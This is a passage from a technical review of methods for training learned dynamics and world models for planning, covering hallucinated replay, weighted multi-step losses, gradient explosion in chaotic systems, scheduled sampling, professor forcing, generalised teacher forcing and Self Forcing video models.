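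The theorem requires the environment to be deterministic and ρ to be "blind", meaning that each action may depend on earlier actions but not on the state. Random actions and fixed action sequences qualify. The blindness condition applies only to actions inside the planner's rollouts, so the agent can still react to what it observes when it makes a new plan.

For the whole algorithm, Talvitie proves that the average policy over all rounds falls short of any comparison policy π by at most

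8M/(1 − γ) · c(π) · Σ (ε_class(t) + regret(t)) + planner error.

If the model class contains an accurate model for each step, a no-regret learner will find these models. The proof assumes unlimited samples in each round. It also doesn't guarantee the best combination of models, because a larger error at one step might give later models easier inputs, and the algorithm doesn't search for such tradeoffs.

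All these quantities measure the probability of the exact next state, so for a deterministic model of a robot with continuous positions, the bounds are as uninformative as the simulation lemma.

### Why a perfect model can have a non-zero error

Talvitie uses a coin to show why the environment must be deterministic. From the starting state, a fair flip leads to heads or tails, and the coin then stays that way. When a perfect model runs in parallel with the environment, their flips are independent, so the outcomes differ half the time. If the model's coin lands heads and the environment's lands tails, the model correctly predicts that heads will stay heads, but the training target is tails. The two next-state distributions are then at the maximum distance of 2, so the hallucinated error averages 1 at every step after the flip.

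Training on these pairs would damage the perfect model. Half of the pairs with heads as input have tails as their target, so the model that fits them best flips the coin again at every step. This model still gives the right probability of tails at any single step, but the wrong probability that tails appears at some point in a trajectory. If tails is an unsafe state, the true chance of reaching it within ten steps is 50%, but the retrained model predicts 99.9%.

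The problem affects any method that improves long predictions by comparing a trajectory sampled from the model with a separate one from the environment. Such a comparison cannot distinguish a model error from a different but legitimate random outcome. Data as Demonstrator has the same difficulty, because a recording is also a single draw from the environment. Talvitie responds that apparent randomness is often complexity that the model cannot capture, as when a wheel slips on debris, and that Atari games are deterministic although they look random to players.

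Even in a deterministic environment, a perfect model can have a non-zero error if a random policy acts separately in the model and in the environment. Suppose the agent now has two actions, one that sets the coin to heads and one that sets it to tails. The policy picks a side at random and afterwards always chooses the action that keeps the coin on that side. It may pick heads in the model and tails in the environment, so the predicted and actual states differ.

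Using the environment's actions in both rollouts prevents this mismatch but leaves a gap in the training data. Suppose the wheeled robot brakes whenever it comes within half a metre of the forbidden zone. The real robot is 0.6 metres away and keeps moving, while the model predicts that it is 0.4 metres away. The training example then pairs the predicted position with the action "keep moving". When the planner later simulates the same policy, it will brake at 0.4 metres, and the model may have no training on braking from there. Theorem 8 therefore covers a planner that scores fixed sequences of motor commands, but not one that simulates an ordinary feedback policy.

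Talvitie left relaxing the two conditions as an open problem, and later work has made progress on related losses. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) studies methods that compare the value of a predicted state with the value of the real one. If the two states are sampled independently, the expected loss contains an extra term, the variance of the value under the model, and so favours models with too little randomness. For example, suppose the environment flips a fair coin, heads is worth 1 and tails 0, and the model predicts heads with probability p. The expected squared difference between the predicted and real values is 1/2 for every p, so a model that always predicts heads has the same expected loss as one that correctly predicts a fair coin.

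Their correction draws several samples from the model, estimates the variance and subtracts it. In the coin example, this leaves (p − ½)² + ¼, which is lowest for the fair coin. Across 1,000 random test problems, the corrected loss gave the most accurate values except where the environment was nearly deterministic. But it matches only the average value of the predicted states, which can be right even when individual states are wrong. Voelcker and colleagues therefore recommend a separate, standard loss for learning the value function. *λ-models* (2023) had already found that the value estimates of MuZero, a planning algorithm that uses such a loss, are biased in stochastic environments even with a correct model.

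Another option is to compare distributions of transitions instead of pairs. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2020) proves a bound for this approach that needs neither condition, but the bound weakens as the policy differs more from the one that collected the data.

### The Shooter experiments

Talvitie compared the three algorithms directly on the shooting game, called Shooter. Each shot costs 1 point, hitting a target earns 10, and hitting its bullseye earns another 10. The planner used 50 random rollouts of depth 15 at every step, and the model predicted each pixel from a 7 × 7 neighbourhood in the current image. In every round, the algorithm collected 500 training rollouts and then played one 30-step episode. Talvitie averaged the scores over 50 trials.

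| Algorithm | Moving bullseyes (no perfect model in the class) | Fixed bullseyes (perfect model in the class) |
|---|---|---|
| DAgger | Poor | Poor |
| DAgger-MC | Fails | Good |
| Hallucinated DAgger-MC | Good | Worse than DAgger-MC |

With moving bullseyes, DAgger-MC failed even with a separate model for each step, so the training inputs made the difference. With fixed bullseyes, hallucinated training was a disadvantage because noisy inputs slowed the later models' learning. Generating ν from the optimal policy helped every algorithm, but that policy would not be available in a real problem.

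The performance guarantee is far too loose to predict performance in this game, so it does not explain the success with moving bullseyes. With γ = 0.9 no policy can earn more than 10M, so a bound of 80M · c(π) · Σ ε is informative only if the errors of the 14 models add up to less than 1/8, an average of about 0.9% each. Whenever a bullseye is in the centre of its target, the model's prediction of its direction is a guess, so the predicted next image must be wrong at least half the time on average. The score is still good because a misplaced bullseye lowers it only slightly if the targets stay intact. The ordering of the bounds does suggest which error to reduce.

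### The training feedback loop

Fourteen models for 15 steps require a lot of computation, so Talvitie also tried a single model for all steps, using the game with fixed bullseyes, where a perfect model exists. In every experiment, the training rollouts started short and grew by one step every ten rounds. The single model did well while the rollouts were short, but its performance collapsed as they lengthened. The final result was better when the limit on rollout length was shorter.

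The collapse comes from a feedback loop, because changing the model changes both its predictions and the inputs it trains on next. Suppose a rollout has decayed into an image with no targets, while the real game still shows three. Pairing the two trains the model to predict that targets can appear in an empty image. In the next round it adds targets where none belong, which makes its rollouts worse, and training it to correct those rollouts introduces still larger errors.

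Using a separate model for each step breaks the loop because no model's training inputs depend on its own predictions. The first model always trains on real states, and each later model trains on inputs produced only by the models for earlier steps. Once the first model stops changing, the inputs to the second stop changing too, and so on down the rollout.

Limiting the length of training rollouts is a less demanding remedy, but it has no guarantee and no principled way to choose the length. The best length also varies by system, since longer rollouts worked better on the four-legged robot described earlier.

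### Learning the reward or cost as well

The guarantees so far assume a known reward function. Talvitie (2018), in *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model*, shows that even a correct one can fail on predicted states. If the model cannot draw the explosion that marks a hit, a rule that checks for explosions will give no reward for the hit. The remedy is to store the predicted state with the reward that the real system produced at the same step, and to train a reward model R̂ on these pairs. Under the same two conditions,

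value error ≤ Σ γ^(t−1) · E|R(s, a) − R̂(z, a)|,

with the sum running from t = 1 to H. This bound has no separate term for errors in the predicted states. A wrong state does no harm if the reward model assigns it the right reward. Talvitie also proves that the bound is at least as tight as one that adds the reward error in real states to the hallucinated error of the dynamics model.

Talvitie tested this in Shooter with a planning depth of 20, again over 50 trials. The dynamics model trained on only the first one or two steps of each rollout, which avoided the feedback loop, while the reward model trained on all of them. Talvitie then narrowed the pixel neighbourhood to 7 × 5, so that the model could not predict the explosions. Hallucinated DAgger-MC failed with the correct reward function and did poorly with a reward model trained on real states, but with one trained on predicted states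 it performed about as well as a planner with a perfect model. In the game with moving bullseyes, training the reward model on predicted states even raised DAgger-MC above random play.

A safety cost could replace the reward in the bound, although these experiments did not include one. Suppose the robot's model consistently predicts positions five centimetres short of the true ones. A hand-written check of the zone's border will miss the first five centimetres of every entry. A cost model trained on predicted positions and real costs can learn to place the border five centimetres earlier. The bound would limit only the error in average discounted cost, so the model could still miss a rare violation.

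## Losses summed over several predicted steps

Hallucinated replay and Data as Demonstrator train a model to recover from a wrong state, but they take that state as given. Training with a multi-step loss also changes the earlier predictions that led to the wrong state. The model makes a rollout, the loss sums the errors over all steps, and the gradient passes back through the whole rollout. The drawback is that gradients grow or shrink along a rollout much as errors do.

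### The weighted multi-step loss

Let s(0) be a recorded state and ŝ(j) the model's prediction j steps later under the recorded actions. *A Multi-step Loss Function for Robust Learning of the Dynamics* defines the weighted multi-step loss as

L = α(1)·‖ŝ(1) − s(1)‖² + α(2)·‖ŝ(2) − s(2)‖² + … + α(H)·‖ŝ(H) − s(H)‖²,

where the weights α(j) add up to 1. Setting α(1) = 1 gives the one-step loss, and setting every weight to 1/H counts all steps equally. Training repeats this loop:

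1. Pick a recorded stretch of H steps and set the model's state to the first recorded state.
2. Predict the next state from the model's state and the recorded action.
3. Multiply the squared error of the prediction by the weight for that step and add it to the loss.
4. Make the prediction the model's new state and return to step 2, until the rollout has H steps.
5. Compute the gradient of the total loss and adjust the model's parameters to reduce it.

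The trained model still predicts one step at a time, so a planner can use it like any other one-step model. Each update takes about H times as much computation as a one-step update.

Errors usually grow along a rollout, so the last few steps dominate a loss that weights all steps equally. In *Multi-timestep models for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, models trained with more weight on later steps made better long predictions than a one-step model but worse short ones.

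### The gradient through two steps

Changing a parameter θ affects the second prediction in two ways. It changes how the model processes ŝ(1), and it changes ŝ(1) itself:

dŝ(2)/dθ = [∂f̂/∂θ at ŝ(1)] + J(1) · [∂f̂/∂θ at s(0)].

J(1) is the model's Jacobian at ŝ(1), the matrix of how much each output changes per small change in each input. Stop-gradient training drops the second term.

Suppose the wheeled robot is coasting, and its model predicts position p and velocity v by

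p(k+1) = p(k) + b·v(k) and v(k+1) = c·v(k).

The parameter c is the fraction of its speed that the robot keeps at each step. If b is right but c is too high, the predicted position is correct after one step and too far along after two. The two-step position is p(0) + b·v(0) + b·c·v(0), so following the full gradient of its error lowers c. With a stop-gradient, the predicted velocity v̂(1) is treated as a constant, so the position error has no gradient with respect to c. Training can reduce that error only by lowering b, which was already right. The model can learn c only from the velocity errors, which is harder when the velocity readings are noisy.

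### Why long gradients explode or vanish

Over a longer rollout, the effect of an early prediction on a late one is a product of Jacobians:

dŝ(H)/dŝ(k) = J(H−1) · … · J(k+1) · J(k).

If each factor multiplies a change by 1.1, fifty of them multiply it by 117, so the errors at the end of the rollout dominate the update and can make it far too large. If each factor multiplies the change by 0.9, only 0.5% of it remains after fifty, so the errors at the end carry almost no information about the early predictions that contributed to them.

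Mikhaeil, Monfared and Durstewitz (2021), in *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs*, connected this product to the Lyapunov exponent λ, the average rate at which nearby trajectories separate:

λ = the limit, as T grows, of (1/T) · log ‖J(T) · … · J(2)‖.

Chaotic systems have a positive λ. The paper proves that the gradient stays bounded if a recurrent network settles into a stable fixed point or cycle, and that it diverges for almost every starting state if the network's behaviour is chaotic. The theorems concern recurrent networks, but the argument about the product of Jacobians holds for any model that computes each state from the previous one, with or without external inputs such as actions.

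Changing the architecture cannot solve the problem, because a model must be chaotic itself to reproduce a chaotic system. *Generalized Teacher Forcing for Learning Chaotic Dynamics* (2023) also points this out. A model that cannot be chaotic will fit the data badly. Gradient clipping, which scales down large gradients before each update, did not help much either. Mikhaeil and colleagues found that networks trained with clipping reproduced two standard chaotic systems much worse than networks that restarted from the data at suitable intervals.

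These results describe the limit of an infinitely long rollout, so the gradient can still be useful over a few steps. The paper recommends using the time in which a small error doubles, (ln 2)/λ, as a guide to the training length. An error that grows by 10% a step doubles in about seven steps. On the Lorenz system, a simple chaotic model of convection, an interval of 30 steps worked well, while 5 was too short and 200 too long. The doubling time was also a good guide for temperature records from Jena, Germany. The researchers judged the networks by the overall shape and frequencies of their trajectories, not by prediction error.

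The method resets the network to a state computed from the data at each interval. If the recordings contain the dynamics model's full state, this amounts to a multi-step loss with a prediction horizon H equal to the interval.

### How much the gradients contribute

Training on rollouts changes both the model's inputs and its gradients. *Differentiability in Unrolled Training of Neural Physics Simulators on Transient Dynamics* (List, Chen and colleagues, 2024) separated the two effects by comparing training on single steps, on rollouts with a stop-gradient after each step, and on rollouts with the full gradient. The stop-gradient version is hallucinated replay with new training pairs generated at every update.

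They trained more than 400 networks on physical systems that included turbulent flow, the wake behind a cylinder and the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard test case for chaos. In "correction" tasks, the network corrected the output of a coarse numerical solver at every step, while in "prediction" tasks it predicted each step without a solver, as learned dynamics models usually do.

In the correction tasks, the changed inputs lowered the average error by 33% compared with one-step training, and the gradients lowered it by a further 15%. If both figures are shares of the one-step error, the inputs account for about two thirds of the total reduction. In the prediction tasks, the changed inputs lowered the error by 41% and the gradients by a further 30%. The inputs account for more than half of this reduction, whether the 30% is a share of the original error or of the error that remained.

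The results behind these averages varied with network size. In the prediction tasks, the smaller networks did best with the stop-gradient, while the larger ones benefited from the full gradient. In the correction tasks, the full gradient was consistently best, and some large networks trained with the stop-gradient did worse than one-step networks.

A stop-gradient prevents the gradient from exploding, but it doesn't permit longer training rollouts. Over a rollout of H steps, it keeps H terms of the gradient and omits H(H − 1)/2, so the update approximates the true gradient less well as the rollout grows. It omits one term and keeps two at two steps, but omits 15 and keeps six at six steps. On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, where errors grow by a factor of e in about 12 steps, stop-gradient training broke down beyond 6 steps and full-gradient training beyond 18.

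Adding a solver affected accuracy much more than the choice of gradient did. Networks trained with the stop-gradient were on average 13.3 times as accurate when correcting a coarse solver as when predicting alone. Engineers who already have a rough physical simulator can use it this way even if they cannot differentiate through it.

### Truncation and curricula

Choosing a small H is the simplest way to keep gradients manageable. Truncation keeps the long rollout but cuts the gradient into shorter sections. List and colleagues saw no real improvement when they divided a six-step gradient into two or three sections. Leaving the first step out of the loss and the gradient, as in the pushforward trick, helped slightly. The full gradient worked best when training began with single steps and later moved to six-step rollouts.

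Cutting the gradient is not enough if the rollout has already drifted away from the data. Mikhaeil and colleagues trained a network on short windows, starting each one from the network's own last state instead of a state computed from the data. This ruined the results even at the best window length.

A curriculum starts training with short rollouts and gradually lengthens them, because an untrained network's rollouts can diverge within a few steps and make the gradients useless. For the cylinder wake, List and colleagues trained on 1, then 4, then 16 steps. In simulated control tasks, however, Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021) found in *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* that increasing the horizon during training led to lower rewards than keeping it fixed. The two results are compatible if a curriculum is needed only for long rollouts. List and colleagues needed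 none for three-step rollouts, and Lutter and colleagues obtained their best rewards with three to five steps.

Another option is to reduce the weight on each successive predicted step, which limits the influence of errors at later steps without removing them from the loss. How quickly the weights should decline depends partly on the noise in the data.

### Why noisy data can favour a second step

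*A Multi-step Loss Function for Robust Learning of the Dynamics* works this out for a system with a single number as its state. The true state follows s(k+1) = θ*·s(k), with θ* between −1 and 1. Each later reading o(k) contains independent noise ε(k) of variance σ², but the starting state s(0) is exact. The model multiplies the state by θ, so the two-step loss is

α·(θ·s(0) − o(1))² + (1 − α)·(θ²·s(0) − o(2))².

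If all the weight is on the first step (α = 1), the best estimate is

θ̂ = o(1)/s(0) = θ* + ε(1)/s(0).

If all the weight is on the second step (α = 0), it is

θ̂ = √(o(2)/s(0)) = √(θ*² + ε(2)/s(0)),

provided that θ* is positive and the noise does not make the ratio negative.

The one-step estimate is correct on average and has a variance of σ²/s(0)². The two-step estimate is biased, but for small noise its variance is about σ²/(4θ*²·s(0)²), which is lower than the one-step variance when θ* exceeds 1/2. Under that condition, a small change in θ moves the second prediction more than the first, so the second reading contains more information about θ.

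Weighting the two steps equally uses both readings. For small noise, this reduces the variance to about σ²/((1 + 4θ*²)·s(0)²), which is lower than using either step alone. With θ* = 0.78, the variance is 71% lower than with the one-step loss, compared with 59% lower when all the weight is on the second step. In the paper's simulations, equal weights also gave a lower variance than the one-step loss, with no significant bias.

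The second reading explains only part of the advantage. When the paper gave the one-step model that reading as an extra training pair, the model's variance fell by less than with the multi-step loss, and its estimates became biased because the input now included the noise in o(1).

The loss must keep some weight on the first step. If θ* is 0.78, a model with θ = −0.78 predicts the second state perfectly but gets the sign of the first one wrong. A gradient method can settle near such a false solution if the second step has more than about 77% of the weight. When a neural network with two parameters was fitted in the same paper, its average error over one and two steps was lowest with three quarters of the weight on the first step.

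### Prediction gains by noise level

The same paper then trained neural networks on eight data sets from three simulated systems: a cart that must swing up a pole, a swimming snake and a running two-legged "half-cheetah". It added noise of up to 5% of the state range. The loss covered 2, 3, 4 or 10 steps, with weights proportional to β^j. For each case, it chose the β that gave the best long-horizon accuracy on validation data. With β = 0.5 and ten steps, the first three steps carry 88% of the weight.

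The table compares one-step training with the ten-step loss. Each figure is R2, the share of variance explained, averaged over prediction horizons from 1 to 100. "Random" data come from random actions and "medium" data from a half-trained policy. The other datasets come from a policy while it was learning.

| Data set | No noise | 1% noise | 2% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole, random | 0.972 → 0.986 | 0.864 → 0.954 | 0.508 → 0.836 |
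| Cart and pole, mixed replay | 0.812 → 0.931 | 0.541 → 0.679 | 0.428 → 0.457 |
| Cart and pole, full replay | 0.705 → 0.880 | 0.714 → 0.683 | 0.530 → 0.541 |
| Swimmer, random | 0.983 → 0.974 | 0.934 → 0.943 | 0.865 → 0.891 |
| Swimmer, mixed replay | 0.609 → 0.735 | 0.874 → 0.920 | 0.850 → 0.883 |
| Half-cheetah, random | 0.755 → 0.766 | 0.737 → 0.725 | 0.704 → 0.731 |
| Half-cheetah, medium | 0.516 → 0.640 | 0.691 → 0.710 | 0.718 → 0.702 |
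| Half-cheetah, medium replay | 0.541 → 0.771 | 0.709 → 0.773 | 0.687 → 0.750 |

The ten-step loss gave the higher score in 20 of the 24 cases. Losses over fewer steps were less dependable. For example, on the noise-free half-cheetah "medium" data, the two-step loss lowered R2 from 0.516 to 0.268, which the paper attributes to training that settled on a poor solution.

The paper concludes that the loss is particularly useful for noisy data. The first row of the table strongly supports this, as the gain rises from 0.01 to 0.33. But the average gain across all eight data sets is 0.10 without noise, 0.04 at 1% noise and 0.06 at 2%. One reason is that the one-step model did better with noise than without it on three data sets. Noise in the inputs may have stabilised the model, as deliberately added noise does, leaving less error for the multi-step loss to correct.

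The best weights were concentrated on the first few steps. The paper measures this with an effective horizon, the average step number weighted by α(j). For the ten-step loss, this horizon was 2.1 without noise and between 2.2 and 2.7 with noise. The later steps therefore served more to correct the one-step loss than to replace it.

A model that predicts its own uncertainty can also learn the weights, because maximum likelihood gives less weight to steps with a high predicted variance. In a two-step test, such a model put most of the weight on the first step with clean data, but balanced the weight between the two steps at 1% noise. Its long rollouts were inaccurate, so the paper's main experiments did not use this method.

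### Accuracy and reward in control tasks

The paper also tested whether better predictions led to better control, using only the cart-and-pole "mixed replay" data set and assuming a known reward function. A policy was trained entirely on rollouts of the model, and a planner then improved the policy's choices by comparing 500 sequences of 20 actions.

Without noise, the one-step model reached a return of nearly 700, while a successful policy reaches more than 800. Models trained on two or four steps did slightly better. The ten-step model did worse than the one-step model, even though its R2 on this data set was higher (0.931 compared with the one-step model's 0.812). Weighting the steps equally raised the ten-step model's return, but not to the one-step model's level. One-step models are therefore a strong baseline when the dynamics are deterministic and the observations are free of noise.

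At 1% noise, every model's return fell sharply, and the models with the best R2 did no better than those trained with a one-step loss. There was a marginal gain only when the ten-step weights were chosen by return. In a later version of the work, *A Study of the Weighted Multi-step Loss Impact on the Predictive Error*, Benechehab, Thomas and colleagues (2024) are more cautious and report no improvement under noise. They suggest three possible causes: low prediction error is not quite what a policy needs, gradients through long rollouts are hard to optimise, and the number of possible weightings grows exponentially with the horizon.

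Earlier studies with equal weights had also found that short training horizons worked best for control. *Algorithmic Framework for Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantees* (2018) tried 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps on a simulated four-legged robot and chose 2 for all its tasks. In a separate comparison, 2 or 4 steps could raise the return and 8 could lower it. Based on the paper's theory, the loss used the unsquared distance between the predicted and true changes of state. Squaring the distance gave significantly worse results on four of the five tasks.

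Lutter and colleagues tested planners that looked at least 50 steps ahead. Training on three to five steps gave the highest rewards, and training on up to ten steps still did better than training on one. The gain was small for a walking robot and a cart and pole, but spinning an object with a finger and catching a ball in a cup earned high rewards only with the multi-step loss. On these last two tasks, very long training horizons reduced the reward, even though the error on half-second predictions kept falling. None of their models was good enough to control a humanoid.

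*A Multi-step Loss Function for Robust Learning of the Dynamics* suggests that longer horizons failed in these studies because the loss at each step was weighted equally. Lutter and colleagues' results count against this explanation, since their prediction error improved with longer horizons despite equal weights. The ten-step model in *A Multi-step Loss Function* also counts against it, since that model produced a weaker policy even with tuned weights. The earlier tests on a four-legged robot favoured 32 steps, but they measured how quickly small errors die out rather than reward.

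Byravan, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating model-based planning and planner amortization for continuous control*, summed the loss over ten equally weighted predicted steps for two simulated walking robots. With a model trained in advance on a successful agent's data, their planner scored 365 on moving a four-legged robot to target poses, close to the 400 it scored with the true simulator. For walking forward, it scored 280 with the model and 780 with the simulator. The horizon was fixed at ten, so these results do not show whether a shorter one would have worked better.

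## Teacher forcing and rollout training in recurrent and latent world models

Most of the methods so far assume that the model's input describes the system completely, but sensors rarely provide such a description. A single camera image shows where the wheeled robot is, but not how fast it is moving. Many dynamics models therefore carry a memory h, a list of numbers that they update at every step from the latest observation x and action a:

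h(k) = g(h(k−1), x(k), a(k)), with the prediction x̂(k+1) = r(h(k)).

A recurrent network keeps a memory that it updates with an input x(k) at each step. Under teacher forcing, x(k) is always the recorded observation, so the memory summarises a real history. In a rollout, x(k) is the model's last prediction, so errors in that prediction enter the memory and can stay there.

Suppose the robot's sensors report only its position, 50 times a second, and the memory estimates velocity from the last two positions. A one-centimetre error in a predicted position shifts the velocity estimate by half a metre per second. Teacher forcing provides no examples of such errors, because it replaces each predicted position with the recorded one.

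In *Professor Forcing*, Lamb, Goyal and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network to generate singing and compared its hidden states when it ran on recorded inputs with those when it ran on its own outputs. After 500 steps, the two sets of states occupied clearly separate regions, so the network was predicting from states unlike any it had held during training.

Rollout training removes this mismatch, but early in training the model's predictions are so poor that the memory contains little useful information. Several methods therefore combine recorded and predicted inputs.

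### Scheduled sampling

Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, proposed a gradual transition for networks that generate text one token (a word or symbol) at a time. Before each prediction, the algorithm uses the recorded token as input with probability ε, and otherwise a token from the model. The target is always the recorded next token. Training starts with ε near 1 and lowers it, for example by

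ε = k/(k + exp(i/k)),

where i counts the updates and k sets the speed. The gradient does not pass through the model's choice of token, so the method resembles hallucinated replay with a new coin flip at every step.

The main test was writing captions for photographs. Both scores in the table measure overlap with human captions, and higher is better.

| Inputs during training | BLEU-4 | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
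| Recorded tokens only | 28.8 | 89.5 |
| Scheduled sampling | 30.6 | 92.1 |
| Same schedule, with random tokens | 29.2 | 90.9 |
| Model's own tokens only | 11.2 | 49.7 |

Random tokens produced about a fifth of the gain on one score and half of it on the other, so part of the benefit came from simply disturbing the inputs, as with the random noise that engineers add to physical simulators.

Training only on the model's own tokens failed badly at captioning. It also failed at parsing sentences, where there is usually only one correct answer, so the ambiguity of captions cannot fully explain the failure. Randomly choosing between true and model-generated tokens once per caption instead of once per token did as badly, and Bengio and colleagues suspect that consecutive errors amplify each other early in training. Dynamics models have less trouble early in training, because even a prediction of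 no change is nearly right over a fiftieth of a second.

### Huszár's objection

Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, showed that scheduled sampling favours the wrong model even with unlimited data. The argument uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL[P‖Q], the average of log(P/Q) over samples from P, which is zero only when the two distributions are equal. Let P be the true distribution of a sequence of two symbols, x₁ and x₂, and Q the model's. Scheduled sampling then minimises

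KL[P(x₁)‖Q(x₁)]
+ ε × average over x₁ from P of KL[P(x₂|x₁)‖Q(x₂|x₁)]
+ (1 − ε) × average over x₁ from Q of KL[P(x₂)‖Q(x₂|x₁)].

The correct model makes the first two terms zero, but generally not the third. When x₁ comes from the model, the target x₂ comes from a recording that may have begun with a different x₁. The best prediction for such pairs is the overall frequency of each x₂, whatever x₁ is.

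Suppose a robot passes an obstacle on the left in half the recordings and on the right in the other half, and never switches sides. With ε = 1/2, a quarter of the training pairs have an input on one side and a target on the other. The model that fits them best switches sides, through the obstacle, with probability 25%. At ε = 0 the probability is 50%. As in the earlier coin-flip example, training on independent samples damages a perfect model.

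When ε = 0, the model can reach the optimum by using its memory only to count the symbols it has produced. Huszár speculates that scheduled sampling worked on captions partly because training stopped before it converged.

The objection does not apply if the starting state and the actions determine the whole trajectory, because recordings that share both will then continue in the same way. It applies again when something the model cannot observe, such as a patch of ice, leads to different outcomes from the same starting state and actions.

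### Professor Forcing

Lamb and colleagues avoided the mismatched pairs by comparing whole runs. Their method trains a second network, the discriminator, to tell whether a sequence of memory states and outputs came from a teacher-forced run or a free-running one. The recurrent network trains on the sum of two losses:

average of −log Q(recorded sequence) + average of −log D(b),

where b is the sequence of memory states and outputs in a free run and D(b) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that b came from a teacher-forced run. The first term is the usual likelihood of the recordings. The second rewards free runs that look like teacher-forced ones. A free run needs no recording as its partner, and with a perfect model the two kinds of run have the same distribution, so the discriminator can only guess.

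The two networks have to stay in balance. Lamb and colleagues used the discriminator's gradient only when its accuracy was above 75%, and stopped updating the discriminator when its accuracy was above 99%. In their test on text, training took three times as long as it did with teacher forcing.

Professor Forcing helped most clearly on long sequences. When a handwriting model trained on 50-step recordings generated 1,000 steps, volunteers preferred the Professor Forcing version in 77% of 768 comparisons. For singing, average ratings rose from 1.3 to 2.2 on a scale of 1 to 3. The method made no difference on speech when the training sequences were shorter than 100 steps, or on text generated word by word. The ratings measured how natural the samples seemed, but the experiments did not test whether predictions match what will happen after a particular action, which a planner also needs.

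### Generalised teacher forcing

Where scheduled sampling picks either the recorded or the predicted input, generalised teacher forcing blends the two at every step. Despite its name, it is a compromise between teacher forcing and rollout training. If ẑ(k) is the predicted memory state and z̄(k) the state inferred from the recording, the next prediction starts from

z̃(k) = (1 − α)·ẑ(k) + α·z̄(k).

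Setting α = 1 gives teacher forcing and α = 0 gives rollout training. The correction acts on the memory, so the method needs a way to infer the memory from an observation. *Generalized Teacher Forcing for Learning Chaotic Dynamics* infers it by approximately inverting a linear output layer.

Only a fraction 1 − α of the predicted state passes to the next step, so each Jacobian in the gradient is multiplied by 1 − α. The paper proves that the gradient cannot explode if α = 1 − 1/σ, where σ is the largest factor by which one step of the model can stretch a small change. For σ = 1.1, this gives α ≈ 0.09, and a change that would otherwise grow 117-fold over fifty steps does not grow. Stronger forcing can make the gradient vanish. With α = 0.2, at most 0.2% of the change would remain after fifty steps.

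The blend also shrinks the prediction errors during training, because L becomes (1 − α)·L in the error recursion. A forced run therefore stays closer to the recording than a free rollout would, and the model trains on smaller errors than it will face in use. *Teacher Forcing as Generalized Bayes* (2026) describes this mismatch more generally as optimising a loss while an outside intervention changes the model's dynamics.

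Computing σ exactly takes too much computation for most networks, and using the available upper bounds makes the forcing too strong. The paper instead starts with α = 1 and lowers it during training towards an estimate computed from the recorded states. A fixed α chosen by search worked about as well.

The most demanding tests used recordings of a human heartbeat and of brain activity. They compared blending with the method Mikhaeil and colleagues recommend, which resets the memory from the data at intervals. On the heartbeat, blending reduced both the mismatch in the long-run shape of the trajectories (4.3 against 7.1) and the squared error over 20 steps (0.0024 against 0.005). On the brain recording, blending reduced the mismatch in shape from 14 to 2.1, but its 20-step error was more than twice as high (0.55 against 0.25), so it would be the worse choice for a planner that looks 20 steps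 ahead.

The paper did not obtain similar gains with a different recurrent architecture. Its experiments also had no actions. A later training algorithm in *Parallel-in-Time Training of Recurrent Neural Networks for Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (2026) combines the same blend with optional external inputs, which could represent actions.

### Comparing distributions of rollouts

Developers of video models have returned to comparing whole runs. These models generate a video piece by piece, removing noise from each piece with the earlier ones as context. With teacher forcing, that context comes from a real video. *Self Forcing* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead has the model generate the whole video from its own earlier output during training, then applies a loss to the complete result.

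The usual loss is called distribution matching distillation. Each update has five steps:

1. Generate a video, using the model's own output as context.
2. Add random noise to it.
3. With a pretrained diffusion model, the teacher, estimate how to change the noisy video to make it more probable under the teacher's distribution.
4. With a second model, trained continually on the generator's output, estimate how to change the video to make it more probable under the generator's distribution.
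5. Adjust the generator according to the difference between the two estimates.

If the generator's distribution equals the teacher's, the two estimates cancel for every video. In the obstacle example, a rollout that passes on the left needs no correction, even if the latest recording shows the robot passing on the right. Huszár's objection therefore does not apply to this loss, because the loss never uses a separate random outcome as the target for a rollout.

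*From Scores to Samples* (2026) writes this loss as KL[generator‖teacher], averaged over noise levels. Huszár had recommended this direction of the KL divergence for producing realistic samples, but considered it impractical because the true distribution is known only through a finite set of examples. The pretrained teacher provides an estimate of that distribution. The loss therefore trains the generator to match the teacher's distribution, including its mistakes, although *Rolling Forcing* (2025) describes the target as the data distribution.

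The direction of the divergence matters for safety. KL[model‖truth] penalises a model heavily for predicting implausible outcomes but only lightly for missing real ones. Suppose the real robot slips in 1% of runs and the model never predicts a slip but is otherwise correct. KL[model‖truth] is then −ln 0.99, about 0.01, while KL[truth‖model], which maximum likelihood minimises, is infinite. A video model trained to minimise KL[model‖truth] could look realistic and still omit the rare events that cause most violations.

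For planning, both distributions must also depend on the actions. Otherwise a realistic video of the wrong manoeuvre would have a low loss. If the state and actions determine the outcome, there is only one correct trajectory, and an ordinary multi-step loss can use it as a target without bias.

*Connected Self Forcing* (2026) explains that in Self Forcing, each piece of the video receives its own correction, but a stop-gradient keeps that correction from reaching the stored context of earlier pieces. Training therefore cannot use an error late in the video to change how the model stored an earlier piece, which the paper treats as a limitation to overcome.

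Huang and colleagues used Self Forcing to generate video in real time on a single graphics processor, matching or exceeding the quality of much slower models. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) uses the method in a driving simulator, with two denoising steps per frame and a memory limited to the most recent frames. The paper overstates Self Forcing's effect by saying it eliminates compounding errors. *Trajectory Forcing* (2026) reports that colours still shift and images still blur even when training conditions match those in use, so the mismatch cannot be the only cause of these errors.

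### Combined losses in latent world models

A latent world model predicts the features that a separate encoder network extracts from each image, rather than the image itself. Some of these models add a rollout loss to teacher forcing. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) adds a two-step rollout loss to train a model that plans a robot's actions from video.

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) gives a general form. For a recording of T frames with features z(1), …, z(T), the loss is

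L = γ_tf · [1/(T−1)] · Σ ‖ẑ(k+1) − z(k+1)‖₁ + γ_roll · Σ ‖z̃(j+1) − z(j+1)‖₁.

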